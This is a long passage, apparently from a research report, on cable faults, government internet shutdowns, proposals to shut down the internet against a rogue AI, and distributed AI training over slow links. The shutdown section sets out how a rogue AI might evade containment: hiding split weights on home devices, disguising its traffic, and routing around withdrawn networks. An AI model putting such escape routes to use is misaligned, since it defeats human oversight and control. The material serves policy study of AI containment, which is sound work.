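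Indigo West had already broken in Indonesian waters on 3 December 2025. Its operators applied for repair permits two days later, but the repair ship wasn't due to leave until 19 January. GSL's *Indigo-West Submarine Cable System Fault (Perth to Singapore)* records another fault near Perth on 17 December, and engineers later found a third. *Indigo West Cable Restored To Full Service* (2026) dates the last repair to 10 February, 69 days after the first break. Gemmell's internet company, Neptune, told customers their connections still worked, with slightly higher delay to Singapore and parts of Europe. A 2021 cut to the Australia Singapore Cable near Perth took only 13 days to repair, a record according to Vocus' *Australia Singapore Cable repairs completed in record time of just 13 days* (2021).

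The number of cables on a map can overstate how many independent routes a region has. Many of the cables between Europe and Asia run close together through the Red Sea. Several of them broke near Jeddah on 6 September 2025, and connections slowed in Pakistan, India and the Gulf. Microsoft warned its cloud customers to expect longer delays on traffic that normally crossed the Middle East. It kept the service running by sending that traffic over other routes, well before ships could repair the cables.

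Singapore has tried to avoid this kind of concentration. It has spent two decades adding capacity and spreading its cables over different routes, according to *The Strategic Future of Subsea Cables* from CSIS, an American think tank.

### Several breaks at once

With 150 to 200 faults a year and an average wait of 50 days, between 20 and 27 faults would be waiting for a ship on a typical day (200 × 50 / 365 = 27). Operators cope by keeping spare capacity on other cables and rerouting traffic immediately. Two cables broke in the Baltic Sea in November 2024. The ICPC reports that service was not interrupted and that ships repaired both cables within two weeks.

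Rerouting works only if the remaining cables have enough spare capacity. If *k* of a country's *n* equal-capacity cables fail, the rest can carry all its traffic only if it was using no more than (*n* − *k*)/*n* of the total capacity. That limit is 87.5 percent for a country that loses two of 16 cables, and a third for one that loses two of three. In practice, cables differ in capacity and serve different destinations, so a country can run short on one route while others have spare capacity.

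Vietnam lost about 75 percent of its international cable capacity in 2023, when several cables were out of service at the same time, according to ASPI. Nikolich and Gallo count five damaged cables that February and say service was fully restored nine months later.

They warn that in a war an enemy could keep damaging cables in different places faster than ships could repair them. The ships might also be unavailable, because each needs a trained crew, the right spare cable, permission to enter the area and insurance that covers a conflict zone. One of the three companies that repair cables in much of the Pacific is majority-owned by a Chinese state company. In a conflict over Taiwan, China could slow repairs by keeping that company's ships in port. The US Navy retired its own cable ship, *Zeus*, in 2025.

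Repairs can stall even when a ship is available. In March 2024 an African telecoms company reported that approval to repair its damaged cable in the Red Sea could take up to eight weeks. The cable stayed out of service until July. The ICPC says governments may need to protect repair ships and their crews during a conflict.

### Satellites and overland links

Satellites are an alternative to cables that anchors can't damage, but they can't carry nearly as much traffic. About 99 percent of Australia's international connectivity runs through cables, and satellites carry most of the rest, according to *Submarine cables in Australia, Indo-Pacific face growing attack risk* (Pearlman, 2026). To replace the cables, satellites would have to carry about 100 times as much Australian traffic as they do now.

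A satellite of the type that made up most of SpaceX's Starlink network in 2025 can send roughly 100 Gbps to the ground. It would take 360 of them at full capacity to match one Indigo cable, and only a small part of the network is above any one country at a time. Satellites are much more useful if a government decides in advance who can use them. A few gigabits per second could keep emergency services, hospitals and payments going on a small island, but would not be enough for its residents to stream video as well.

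Matsu had a backup microwave link, which sends data by radio between towers. It kept the islands connected in 2023, but the service fell far short of what households and businesses needed. Tong argues that planners should therefore test whether backups can support the services people depend on, not just whether there is a signal.

Overland cables are a much better replacement where a land route is possible. They use the same kind of fibre as undersea cables, so they can carry as much data. Sofia Connect, for example, sells 400 Gbps channels on overland routes, and 90 of them would match the capacity of one Indigo cable. Operators can also reach a broken cable on land by road. But overland routes have to cross borders, and they can't connect island countries such as Tonga to the rest of the world.

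Capacity that operators add in a hurry tends to be small. After the September break, Vocus set up an extra 100 Gbps path between Japan and Guam. The Australia Singapore Cable can carry up to 60 Tbps, 600 times as much.

### Accident or sabotage?

The ICPC believes there has been no verified case of a state sabotaging a cable since the Second World War. It estimates that deliberate damage of all kinds, including theft and vandalism, together with incidents whose intent can't be verified, makes up less than one percent of the total. But in May 2026 Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, described a series of attacks on undersea infrastructure at a "historically unprecedented" scale and frequency, and called it "a documented pattern of behavior".

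The ICPC's figure can't settle this, because the organisation doesn't investigate causes. But the steady number of faults worldwide is good evidence against a large global campaign, though a few deliberate cuts each year near Taiwan or in the Baltic wouldn't noticeably change the total.

MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a count of at least 11 damaged cables in the Baltic between October 2023 and the end of 2025, or about five a year. The ICPC says that the Baltic normally has a few incidents a year, typically from anchors, so the count alone doesn't prove sabotage. Finland prosecuted officers of the tanker *Eagle S* over cables damaged in December 2024. A court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, but an appeals court has since revived it, so it is still unresolved whether the crew meant to damage the cables.

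In the cases around Taiwan, a court sentenced the captain of the *Hong Tai 58* to three years in prison, while prosecutors dropped the case against the captain of the *Hai Hong Gong 66* for lack of evidence. A captain's conviction doesn't show who, if anyone, ordered the damage. Taiwanese authorities linked the 2023 Matsu failures to Chinese vessels, but Tong notes that public evidence didn't establish that Beijing had ordered them.

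Two accusations from 2026 rest mainly on statements by the cables' operators:

- In June Syria's state telecoms company blamed "an act of sabotage" for damage to a cable between Tartous and Alexandria, in Egypt. Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption* reports severe disruption to internet services across Syria.
- In August Bevan Slattery, whose company Subco owns the Indigo cables, pointed to suspicious activity by a vessel near the Perth faults, in a zone where the law restricts anchoring. He also allowed that this might be a coincidence. Australian police told Tom's Hardware's *Two undersea cables reportedly damaged off the coast of Perth* only that they had received a report of a crime and were assessing it.

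In April 2026, Britain and Norway announced that they had uncovered a covert Russian operation in Arctic waters. In September, two unnamed Western officials told Reuters that Russian submersibles had been practising with a secret weapon for disabling cables, near the two that link the Svalbard islands to mainland Norway. British, Norwegian and American forces confronted the vessels and stopped them from finishing the exercise. Russia's defence ministry didn't respond to Reuters, and the Kremlin denies carrying out sabotage in NATO countries. If the officials are right, Russia is preparing to attack cables in a war, though this exercise damaged nothing. ANU National Security College's *Connected and Protected* (2026) predicts that cables will be a high-priority target in any conflict.

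### How useful cable cutting is for disruption

An attacker needs no software skills to cut a cable, and the quality of the victim's security makes no difference. After a cut, software can only move the traffic to another path, if one exists and has enough capacity. The damage also lasts much longer than a route hijack or a traffic flood usually does, even if the attacker does nothing more.

The attacker has little control over who suffers, though. A cable carries traffic for thousands of organisations, perhaps including some the attacker relies on, whereas a hijacker can target one company's addresses. A cut also does not affect traffic that stays on land. Two data centres in the same country would normally stay connected even if every cable on its coast failed, although both might lose contact with other continents.

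How hard it is to isolate a country therefore depends heavily on its geography. One break isolated Tonga, but isolating Australia would mean breaking about 16 cables on different coasts and then stopping the repairs, while navies and cable owners looked for the ships responsible. Against a large country with overland links to its neighbours, a dozen cuts might do little more than slow some connections. Separating whole continents would require a fleet and probably a government's backing.

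## Shutdowns by order, from national blackouts to the proposal to switch off the internet against a rogue AI

A government can disconnect its own country without attacking anything, by ordering the companies that run the networks to stop carrying traffic. They usually obey, because the government licenses or owns them. Some of the longest and most complete outages have started this way. RAND has examined whether the United States could do something similar to the entire internet to stop a rogue AI.

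### Egypt and Afghanistan

Egypt disconnected itself from the internet on the night of 27 January 2011, as protests against President Hosni Mubarak spread. *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (Cowie, 2011) uses the monitoring company Renesys's observations of the global routing table to report that five of the main providers withdrew their routes one after another, the first at 22:12 UTC and the last 13 minutes later. About 3,500 routes disappeared. The gaps between the withdrawals suggest that officials contacted each company in turn and had no central switch.

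One provider, Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online until 31 January. The cables that carry traffic across Egypt between Europe and Asia also kept working, because the companies had withdrawn only the routes to Egyptian addresses. Some people got online by dialling foreign providers over their landlines. The routes returned on 2 February, after five and a half days.

The Taliban government cut Afghanistan off from the internet on 29 September 2025. Several provinces had already lost their fibre connections that month, and officials in those provinces said they wanted to prevent immorality. The monitoring organisation NetBlocks saw connectivity fall to 14 percent of its usual level and then to about 1 percent. Mobile phones failed too, because the masts relied on the same fibre. Airlines cancelled flights at Kabul, banks couldn't operate normally, and United Nations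 aid workers fell back on radios and a few satellite links. Service returned after about 48 hours.

### Iran's gateway

Iran has built its network so that the state can cut it off quickly and keep it cut off for months. Nearly all international traffic passes through the gateway of one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). Universities have a second gateway, which the government also controls.

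*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reconstructs the first of two shutdowns in 2026. Local disruptions began on 29 December 2025, mostly in areas with protests. On 8 January at 11:42 UTC, TIC started withdrawing its IPv6 routes, but few people probably noticed, because IPv6 made up less than 1 percent of incoming traffic. IPv4 traffic began to fall at 16:30 and had almost stopped by 18:45. Even so, about 98 percent of Iran's IPv4 address space stayed in the global routing table.

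During Iran's shutdown, packets from abroad still reached the country's gateway, which discarded them. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) attributes this to null routes, which instruct a router to discard packets for a given destination. Pakistan Telecom seems to have used one against YouTube in 2008, but Iran's null routes didn't leak abroad as that one did. Discarding packets suits a government better than withdrawing routes because it lets the government exempt particular users or services. It also hides the shutdown from anyone who monitors only BGP.

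The second shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel started military operations against Iran. Iran's methods have changed over the years:

| Shutdown | Main method | Length | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Withdrawing some routes, discarding packets | About 6 days | Share of Iran's IPv4 prefixes announced fell from 85% to 55% |
| September 2022 | Nightly cuts to mobile networks | About 100 hours over 2 weeks | Fixed lines stayed up |
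| June 2025 | Filtering at the gateway | 1 to 2 weeks | International traffic fell by about 90% |
| January 2026 | Discarding packets | 10 to 17 days | Machines visible from abroad fell by 98% |
| February to May 2026 | Discarding packets | 86 to 88 days | Machines visible from abroad fell by 99% |

The lengths vary because observers disagree about when service stopped and returned. Amjadi (2026), in *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*, counts 88 days for the last shutdown. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 86 because their data show only a partial cut on 28 February and a collapse the next day.

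They also tested 4,417 Iranian addresses, one in each prefix, from five cities around the world. For weeks about 97 percent did not reply. Then, within about 18 hours on 26 May, roughly 430 addresses changed state, and the tests from all five cities showed the same change. The share of Iran's prefixes in the routing table moved by only 0.2 percentage points. TIC had evidently lifted the block from one place, much as it had imposed it.

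### What kept working

Iran's domestic network, the National Information Network, can run without connections to the rest of the world. It lets the government keep banks, ministries and local apps running while blocking foreign traffic, which is probably why the second shutdown could last so long. At the start of the January shutdown, however, the authorities also cut the domestic network, landlines and the special SIM cards that give trusted users wider access.

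The connections that survived to the outside world fell into several groups:

- Some infrastructure behind the gateway stayed reachable, including the core of the largest mobile network, the state backbone and TIC's own equipment.
- Some Iranian services had copies abroad. The cloud company ArvanCloud seemed to survive, but about 98 percent of the routes to it led to sites outside Iran, where TIC couldn't block them.
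- The video company SabaIdea had 5 of its 15 prefixes on a British content network, and those 5 stayed up.
- Civil rights groups had helped smuggle about 50,000 Starlink terminals into Iran since 2022. The government jammed the signals, and users in some areas lost up to 80 percent of their packets, while others had little trouble.

Bitcoin transactions also recovered during the second shutdown, from roughly 20 percent of their earlier level to more than 75 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026), although total internet traffic stayed below 1 percent. The figures don't show who made the transactions, but they suggest that an activity that needs very little data can continue through a nearly complete blackout.

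Ordinary censorship-avoidance tools were useless in January because they need some local connection to the outside. People turned to apps that pass messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth. One of them, Noghteha, had more than 72,000 downloads in three days, though its makers admit nobody has independently audited its security.

The government worries more about satellites. On 30 September 2026 a deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink spread widely, the state would have to cut the country's electricity in a crisis instead of its internet. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) interprets this as an admission that the shutdown relied on equipment the state physically controls.

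Blackouts are also hard to measure from outside. The scanning company Censys counted about 935,000 machines in Iran before the shutdowns and about 3.3 million after each one. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that most of the extra machines don't exist. Something at the gateway was sending identical replies on behalf of whole blocks of addresses, including addresses that can't belong to any device. During the second shutdown, the apparent number of machines rose sevenfold for the same reason, so anyone who trusted the scans would have concluded that Iran was reconnecting.

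### What the shutdowns cost

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated that Egypt's shutdown directly cost at least $90 million, or $18 million a day. That estimate covers lost telephone and internet services but not wider effects such as lost tourism. At the same daily rate, 87 days would cost about $1.6 billion. This is only a rough guide to Iran's losses, because Iran depends on the internet far more than Egypt did in 2011 but kept a domestic network running. Iran's communications minister has acknowledged direct losses and lower revenue in the technology sector and the digital economy, according to the broadcaster MTV Lebanon (2026).

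Service didn't go back to normal when the blocks ended. In late January, just after the first shutdown of 2026, traffic was at about a quarter of its previous level. Iran allowed a list of approved services, including Google search, ChatGPT and GitHub, and blocked most others. Businesses in a trial at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed address and promise in writing not to misuse their access. In June, *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reported that connections had become slower still and that Instagram and TikTok were hard to reach even with tools for avoiding censorship. *The Internet Returned. Normalcy Did Not* (Sahebi, 2026) argues that the shutdown did psychological damage that reconnection hasn't repaired.

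### Could the United States do this to the whole world?

RAND published Vermeer's paper on rogue AI in November 2025. He assumes that an AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens to destroy the US government or cause a catastrophe for humanity. He looks for measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with global effect. Besides an internet shutdown, he considers nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses might destroy electronics on the ground, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power.

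The national shutdowns are a limited precedent for such a plan. Iran's government had legal power over every operator in the country, and almost all foreign traffic passed through one company. The United States has no such power over operators abroad, and the internet has no central gateway. Vermeer considers three ways around this, which could be combined.

**Withdrawing the routes of the largest networks.** Tier 1 networks are the big carriers that can reach the entire internet through free agreements with one another. If they all withdrew their routes at once, Vermeer expects that nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The plan depends on three assumptions:

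1. The US government could gain control of all or nearly all Tier 1 networks simultaneously.
2. The AI couldn't set up fast routes through smaller networks instead.
3. The networks could stop routing quickly once the government controlled them.

He doubts the first because many of these companies are outside the United States and nobody publishes a definitive list of them. Monitoring systems might also detect the withdrawals and undo them automatically. He thinks the second may be especially unrealistic against a very capable AI.

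The second assumption looks weak even without a clever AI. Arnold, He and colleagues (2020), in *Cloud Provider Connectivity in the Flat Internet*, estimated that Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft could reach more than 76 percent of the internet's networks without using Tier 1 networks or the next tier of large carriers, thanks to their direct links. An AI running in their data centres would therefore keep most of its connections. But all four are American companies, and the US government could order them to switch off the machines.

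Vermeer writes that a complete shutdown would need about 200,000 autonomous systems (ASes) to withdraw their routes, but the routing table of early December 2026 contained about 80,000. His figure may include unused AS numbers, which have no routes to withdraw. Only about 11,000 of the 80,000 carry traffic for others, so the task is smaller than he suggests, though still far beyond what one government could arrange in a crisis.

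He also discusses forging or revoking the cryptographic certificates behind BGPsec, a system for checking every step of a route. This would achieve little because few networks use BGPsec. Many large networks use origin validation, which gives the five regional address registries more influence. For example, a mistaken record took North Korea offline. But only one of the five registries is in the United States, and operators could stop checking the records.

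Vermeer considers shutting down the DNS root servers more manageable. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. The assumptions are that the United States could shut down all 13 servers at once, that the AI needs domain names, and that stored copies of the root's records wouldn't be enough to replace the servers.

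The figures for servers and operators are correct, but the second and third assumptions are doubtful. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after a day, though resolvers may keep the relevant answers for one to six days, as the 2015 attack on the root showed. The root's complete list is also public and only about two megabytes, so anyone, including an AI, can store a copy, and some network operators already do. An AI could also keep a list of the IP addresses it needs. Vermeer points out that DNS solves a human problem, so people would probably suffer more from losing it than the AI would.

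**Disconnecting exchange points and cables.** The first two methods leave the equipment intact, so a capable AI might find a way to use it. Physical disconnection would be more thorough, but Vermeer says it would be physically impossible to disconnect everything on any useful timescale. It would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every country. Explosives or power cuts would need fewer people, but there are probably too many sites to destroy without other countries' help. His figure of more than 1,500 exchange points is higher than the roughly 1,100 to 1,300 listed in directories, but the difference hardly affects the argument.

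As a smaller alternative, he suggests disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables. He thinks this would probably disrupt a large majority of internet traffic. He bases this partly on an estimate that 50 to 70 percent of all traffic passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, in 2016.

That estimate is much disputed, for good reasons. Nobody can measure all internet traffic, because much of it runs over private links whose owners don't publish figures. A large share of what people download is video, which often comes from a cache near the viewer. If half the world's traffic passed through one American county, much of what people in Europe and Asia send each other would have to cross an ocean twice. Loudoun County does have an extraordinary concentration of data centres, and losing them would break many services, as Amazon's outage in Northern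 Virginia did in 2025. But the fact that many people use servers there doesn't mean that everyone's traffic passes through the county.

Vermeer concludes that physical disconnection would slow global traffic without stopping it, because private links and satellites would remain. None of the three methods would remove the AI from any machine, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet. He thinks AI tools are somewhat more likely to work than a shutdown, but the tools are speculative and might get out of control themselves. He mainly recommends planning with other countries in advance and preventing such a crisis.

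### Removing the hubs

The idea of disabling a few important sites has a well-known theory behind it. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) studied networks in which most nodes have few links and a few hubs have very many, and compared removing nodes at random with removing the best-connected ones first. On a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, removing a random 2.5 percent made no difference to the average distance between the remaining nodes, but removing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled it.

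A made-up example shows why. Suppose that 98 percent of the nodes in a large random network have 2 links each, and 2 percent are hubs with 100. The average node has 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 100 = 3.96 links. Hubs hold 2 of those 3.96, so if you follow a random link, you arrive at a hub 50.5 percent of the time. A hub offers 99 onward links and an ordinary node offers 1, which gives an average of

0.505 × 99 + 0.495 × 1 = 50.5

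A large network of this kind stays connected as long as that number is above 1. If 90 percent of the nodes fail at random, the number is still about 5 and a large connected part survives. If only the hubs fail, which make up 2 percent of the nodes, an ordinary node's one onward link still works 49.5 percent of the time, so the average is 0.495 and the network breaks into small pieces.

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) replied in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* that the real internet isn't built like this. A router can handle only a certain amount of traffic in total, so it can have many slow links or a few fast ones. Engineers put routers with many links at the edge, where they collect traffic from homes and offices, and build the core from fast routers with few links each, joined by several alternative paths. Two networks can therefore have the same numbers of links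 per node but respond quite differently to an attack. Removing the routers with the most links from a network designed like the real one mostly cuts off the users attached to them.

This disagreement depends partly on what counts as a node. Albert and colleagues used a map of autonomous systems, on which a large carrier is a single node even though it may own thousands of routers on several continents. Bombing one building wouldn't remove the carrier, but an order to its management might. So their theory fits Vermeer's plan for Tier 1 networks better than his plan for exchange points, because the big networks are present in many buildings and also have private links. Neither theory rules out serious congestion after the loss of the 20 largest exchange points.

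Doyle and colleagues think the internet's main weakness is in its protocols, because working equipment will act on false information. The 2008 YouTube hijack supports this view. One false route made YouTube unreachable for much of the world, which destroying any single exchange point almost certainly couldn't have done.

### Partial measures

A shutdown doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that authorities should aim first for containment, which means stopping an AI from operating freely and spreading, even if it survives. He lists five things that an AI needs in order to operate globally: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Measures against them come in three classes:

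- Class 0 affects one data centre at most.
- Class 1 includes cutting or dividing networks, closing groups of data centres and disabling robots.
- Class 2 shuts down essential infrastructure such as the power supply, and could harm billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical care.

If an AI is deliberately resisting, he recommends going up these steps one at a time and keeping each in place until someone verifies that the threat is gone. For accidents, such as AI programs that compound each other's mistakes, he prefers automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading in a falling stock market.

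Gruetzemacher agrees with Vermeer that a global shutdown would be extremely difficult, but argues that disruption doesn't require one. He also concedes that the AI would probably keep spreading to some extent. Whether partial measures help then depends on how fast the AI spreads compared with how fast it is removed.

Suppose a rogue AI has 1,000 copies. Each day it makes 40 new copies for every 100 that exist, and defenders remove 30 of every 100, so the number grows by 10 percent a day. If disruption halves the copying rate to 20 per 100, the number shrinks by 10 percent a day, and only 42 copies are left after 30 days. If the authorities then restore the network and the old rates return, there are 1,000 copies again about 33 days later. These numbers are invented, but they show how a partial cut could turn growth into decline, and why Gruetzemacher insists on removing the AI before reconnecting.

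The example also shows the main risk, which is that the defenders need the network too. If the cut reduces their removals from 30 to 15, the number of copies keeps growing by 5 percent a day, and the public has suffered a shutdown without any benefit. A partial cut would work best if it slowed the AI much more than the people hunting it, which probably means keeping separate communications for those people.

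Confirming that no copies of the AI are left could be very hard. In a thought experiment, Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) among many home devices and leaves behind a simple program that follows the news. When reports suggest that restrictions are ending, the program reassembles the weights. He says the AI would need access to a large number of devices and might run very slowly. He suggests restarting data centres in a "safe mode" for checks. The surest method would be to leave the networks off or replace the equipment, but he doubts that anyone would choose this unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival.

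With a list of approved services like Iran's, governments could take a middle course, reconnecting hospitals and payments first and adding other services gradually. But most countries lack a single gateway where they could enforce such a list, and an AI might disguise its messages as permitted traffic.

If people know where the AI is running, they may be able to stop it without shutting down the network. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think an AI confined to data centres would be fairly straightforward to shut down. They don't know whether this would be feasible once the AI had spread to personal computers. The last resorts they list for further study include switching off parts of the electricity grid, which Hakami also said Iran would do if it lost control of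 the internet. Barnett et al. note that investigators might trace an AI by its IP addresses, but a network shutdown could destroy that trail.

### What officials wanted in RAND's exercise

A role-playing exercise that Smith and colleagues ran at RAND in 2025 suggests that deciding on a shutdown could be as difficult as carrying it out. In the first half, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knew who was responsible. Participants wanted to identify the attacker before doing almost anything else, because the best responses to different attackers conflicted. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was, they wanted China's help in locking down networks.

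They looked for steps that would make sense in either case, and chose to strengthen the defences of essential infrastructure, isolate data centres that might be compromised and prepare to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Fear of further attacks pushed them towards more drastic action, even if it was itself disruptive.

In all four runs, participants preferred a targeted shutdown to a general one, but they couldn't plan it because they didn't know which machines were most at risk, which infrastructure to unplug first, or how much harm unplugging it would do to the public. Private companies, some of them foreign, own most of the equipment, and participants were unsure how the government could get them to act together. Some wanted manufacturers to build physical off switches into their products, in case the software was already compromised. Others worried that being able to switch off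 so many products would threaten security and civil rights.

Participants got their answer halfway through the exercise. In a real crisis, the answer might take much longer, and the AI could keep spreading meanwhile. The results are weak evidence of what a president would decide, because most participants were analysts and RAND's staff picked out the main themes from their own notes.

Participants in one run pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet system, so the government would need a separate, trusted way to reach companies and allies. All four groups wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis. An internet shutdown would make both channels more urgent, because it would cut the ordinary links between the people who had to agree on when to end it.

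## AI systems spread over several sites, and how much connection they need

A distributed AI is an AI system, or a set of copies of one, that runs at several sites and coordinates over a network. How much a disruption would affect it depends on what it uses the network for. Training a large model across several sites requires fast links for weeks, but if a thousand copies exchanged only short messages, each could need less data than a phone call.

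### Four uses of a network

- Training across sites means adjusting one model on machines in different places. The machines have to exchange large updates over and over again.
- Answering requests means running a finished model for people or programs elsewhere. Each request and reply is usually small, but the connection has to work at that moment.
- Copying means sending the model's weights to a new machine. This moves a lot of data once, and the transfer can stop and resume.
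- Coordination means exchanging plans, results and warnings between copies. The messages are small, and many of them can wait for hours.

Developers measure a model's size by its parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up

10¹² × 4 / 8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes = 500 gigabytes (GB)

That is 4 × 10¹² bits, which takes 4,000 seconds to cross a 1 Gbps link. Text is much smaller. Models process and generate text as tokens, which are fragments of words averaging about four characters, so a million tokens take up about 4 megabytes.

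| What crosses the link | Size | At 1 Gbps | At 20 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million tokens of text | 4 MB | 0.03 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 10 billion parameters at 4 bits | 5 GB | 40 seconds | 33 minutes |
| 72 billion parameters at 4 bits | 36 GB | 5 minutes | 4 hours |
| A trillion parameters at 4 bits | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 56 hours |
| A trillion parameters at 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 4.4 hours | 9 days |

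These are best cases, because real transfers rarely use a link's full capacity. Delay is a separate problem, since even on a high-capacity link a message to another continent and back can take a few tenths of a second. This makes little difference to a file transfer, but it adds up quickly in a task that needs thousands of successive round trips.

### Training with less communication

Large models normally train in one building. Thousands of chips each work through a share of the data and calculate how the weights should change. They average their results over a very fast network and all make the same change. No chip can start the next step until the slowest one has finished.

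Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that this would take 5,000 years for a model with 671 billion parameters over home internet connections with an upload speed of 60 Mbps.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found a way to synchronise far less often. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the data.
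2. Each site trains alone for a set number of steps, sometimes as many as 500.
3. The sites work out how far their weights have moved and average these differences. If θ is the shared starting point and θᵢ is where site *i* ended up, the average over *k* sites is Δ = (1/*k*) Σ (θ − θᵢ).
4. A second procedure uses Δ, and some of the momentum from earlier rounds, to update the shared weights. The next round starts from there.

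With eight groups of machines, the model performed as well as one trained in the ordinary way, and the groups communicated 500 times less. Training also continued when some groups became unavailable.

The company Prime Intellect tried the method over the internet in late 2024, with a 10-billion-parameter model. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 42-day run on up to 14 nodes at once, spread over three continents. Each node had eight high-end graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The nodes trained alone for 100 steps, about 38 minutes, and then synchronised.

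The saving is easy to work out. The slowest links between nodes carried about 500 Mbps, and the usual way of averaging sends roughly twice the size of the data through each link. For 10 billion numbers of 32 bits, that takes

2 × 10¹⁰ × 32 / (5 × 10⁸) = 1,280 seconds

or 21 minutes. A single step took only about 23 seconds of computing, so synchronising after every step would have left the GPUs idle about 98 percent of the time. Jaghouar and colleagues synchronised every 100 steps and shrank each number to 8 bits. On the same slow link, that means 320 seconds of communication for every 38 minutes of computing.

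The measured times were close to this. The median was 103 seconds when all the nodes were in the United States, 382 seconds when Europe was included and 469 seconds when Asia was added too. The GPUs spent 95.7, 85.6 and 83.0 percent of their time computing, respectively.

INTELLECT-1 was much more sensitive to interruptions than to slow links. Every node sent a signal to a central store every two seconds, and the system removed any node that sent none for six seconds. A node that joined had to download the current state of the training from another node. This took 30 to 60 minutes, and the other nodes stopped training in the meantime. A ten-second fault could therefore have stopped the whole group for up to an hour if the node had rejoined at once. When 4 of 12 nodes disappeared together, the team went back to a saved version of the model.

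### The runs of 2025 and 2026

Prime Intellect's next model, with 32 billion parameters, used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes this method as better suited to scattered machines, because they don't have to work in step. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 nodes took part. Most of the computing went into generating attempts. In this kind of training, a node can often generate them with a version of the model that is two to five updates old. The node sends back text and occasionally downloads new weights. If it lost its connection for long, its copy of the model would become outdated and its attempts less useful.

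By March 2026 the largest model trained over the internet had 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could take part. In each round, contributors trained for 20 minutes and then shared only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to 2 bits each, which made each update 146 times smaller than a full one. They kept the remainder and added it to later rounds. Synchronising took 70 seconds on average, so the GPUs were computing 94.5 percent of the time.

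Lidin and colleagues report connection speeds of at most 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads, which are too slow for the 70 seconds. An update 146 times smaller than 72 billion 32-bit numbers is still about 2 GB, and downloading 19 of these at 500 Mbps takes ten minutes. The figures agree if each contributor's connection was about eight times as fast, perhaps because the limit applied to each of its eight GPUs. If each contributor had only 500 Mbps in total, the run would have lost more than a third of its time to communication but could still have finished.

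Most home computers can't hold a model of that size. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) divided a model of 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages, so that each contributor held only one. Every batch of data passed through a machine in each stage and back again. The signals between stages would normally overwhelm a home connection, so the team compressed them about a hundredfold. Machines holding the same stage averaged a small part of their weights while training continued.

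Over 40 days, 330 contributors took part, mostly with consumer GPUs. There were 669 arrivals and 607 departures, or one departure every 95 minutes on average. The system processed about 170,000 tokens per second throughout, and got 63 percent as much training from its computing power as a data centre would have.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model of 12 billion parameters across its data centres in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation.

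| Run | Parameters | Sites | Synchronisation | Cost of communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 nodes, three continents | Every 38 minutes | 4% of time within the US, 17% worldwide |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 contributors per round | Every 20 minutes | 5.5% of time |
| Agora (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors over the run | Continuous between stages | 37% less efficient than a data centre, from all causes |
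| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | Four US regions | Continuous, in the background | Over 20 times faster than conventional methods |

These models are small by the standards of the leading companies. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the biggest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than the biggest ordinary ones. Internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year against 5-fold for ordinary runs, which would close the gap in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen before 2030 because the organisers would struggle to gather enough hardware, though it is more optimistic about bandwidth.

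Spreading the work may also make training less effective. Drawing on a later study of DiLoCo, Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight loses a third of the computing, and suggests that 10,000 nodes might need six times as much computing as a data centre. In 2026, Google found almost no loss in tests with eight groups. Either way, a distributed AI with enough machines could probably keep training, but would learn more slowly than the same machines in one place.

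### Losing machines during training

Machines fail often, even in a data centre. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. In ordinary training, each failure stops the whole run.

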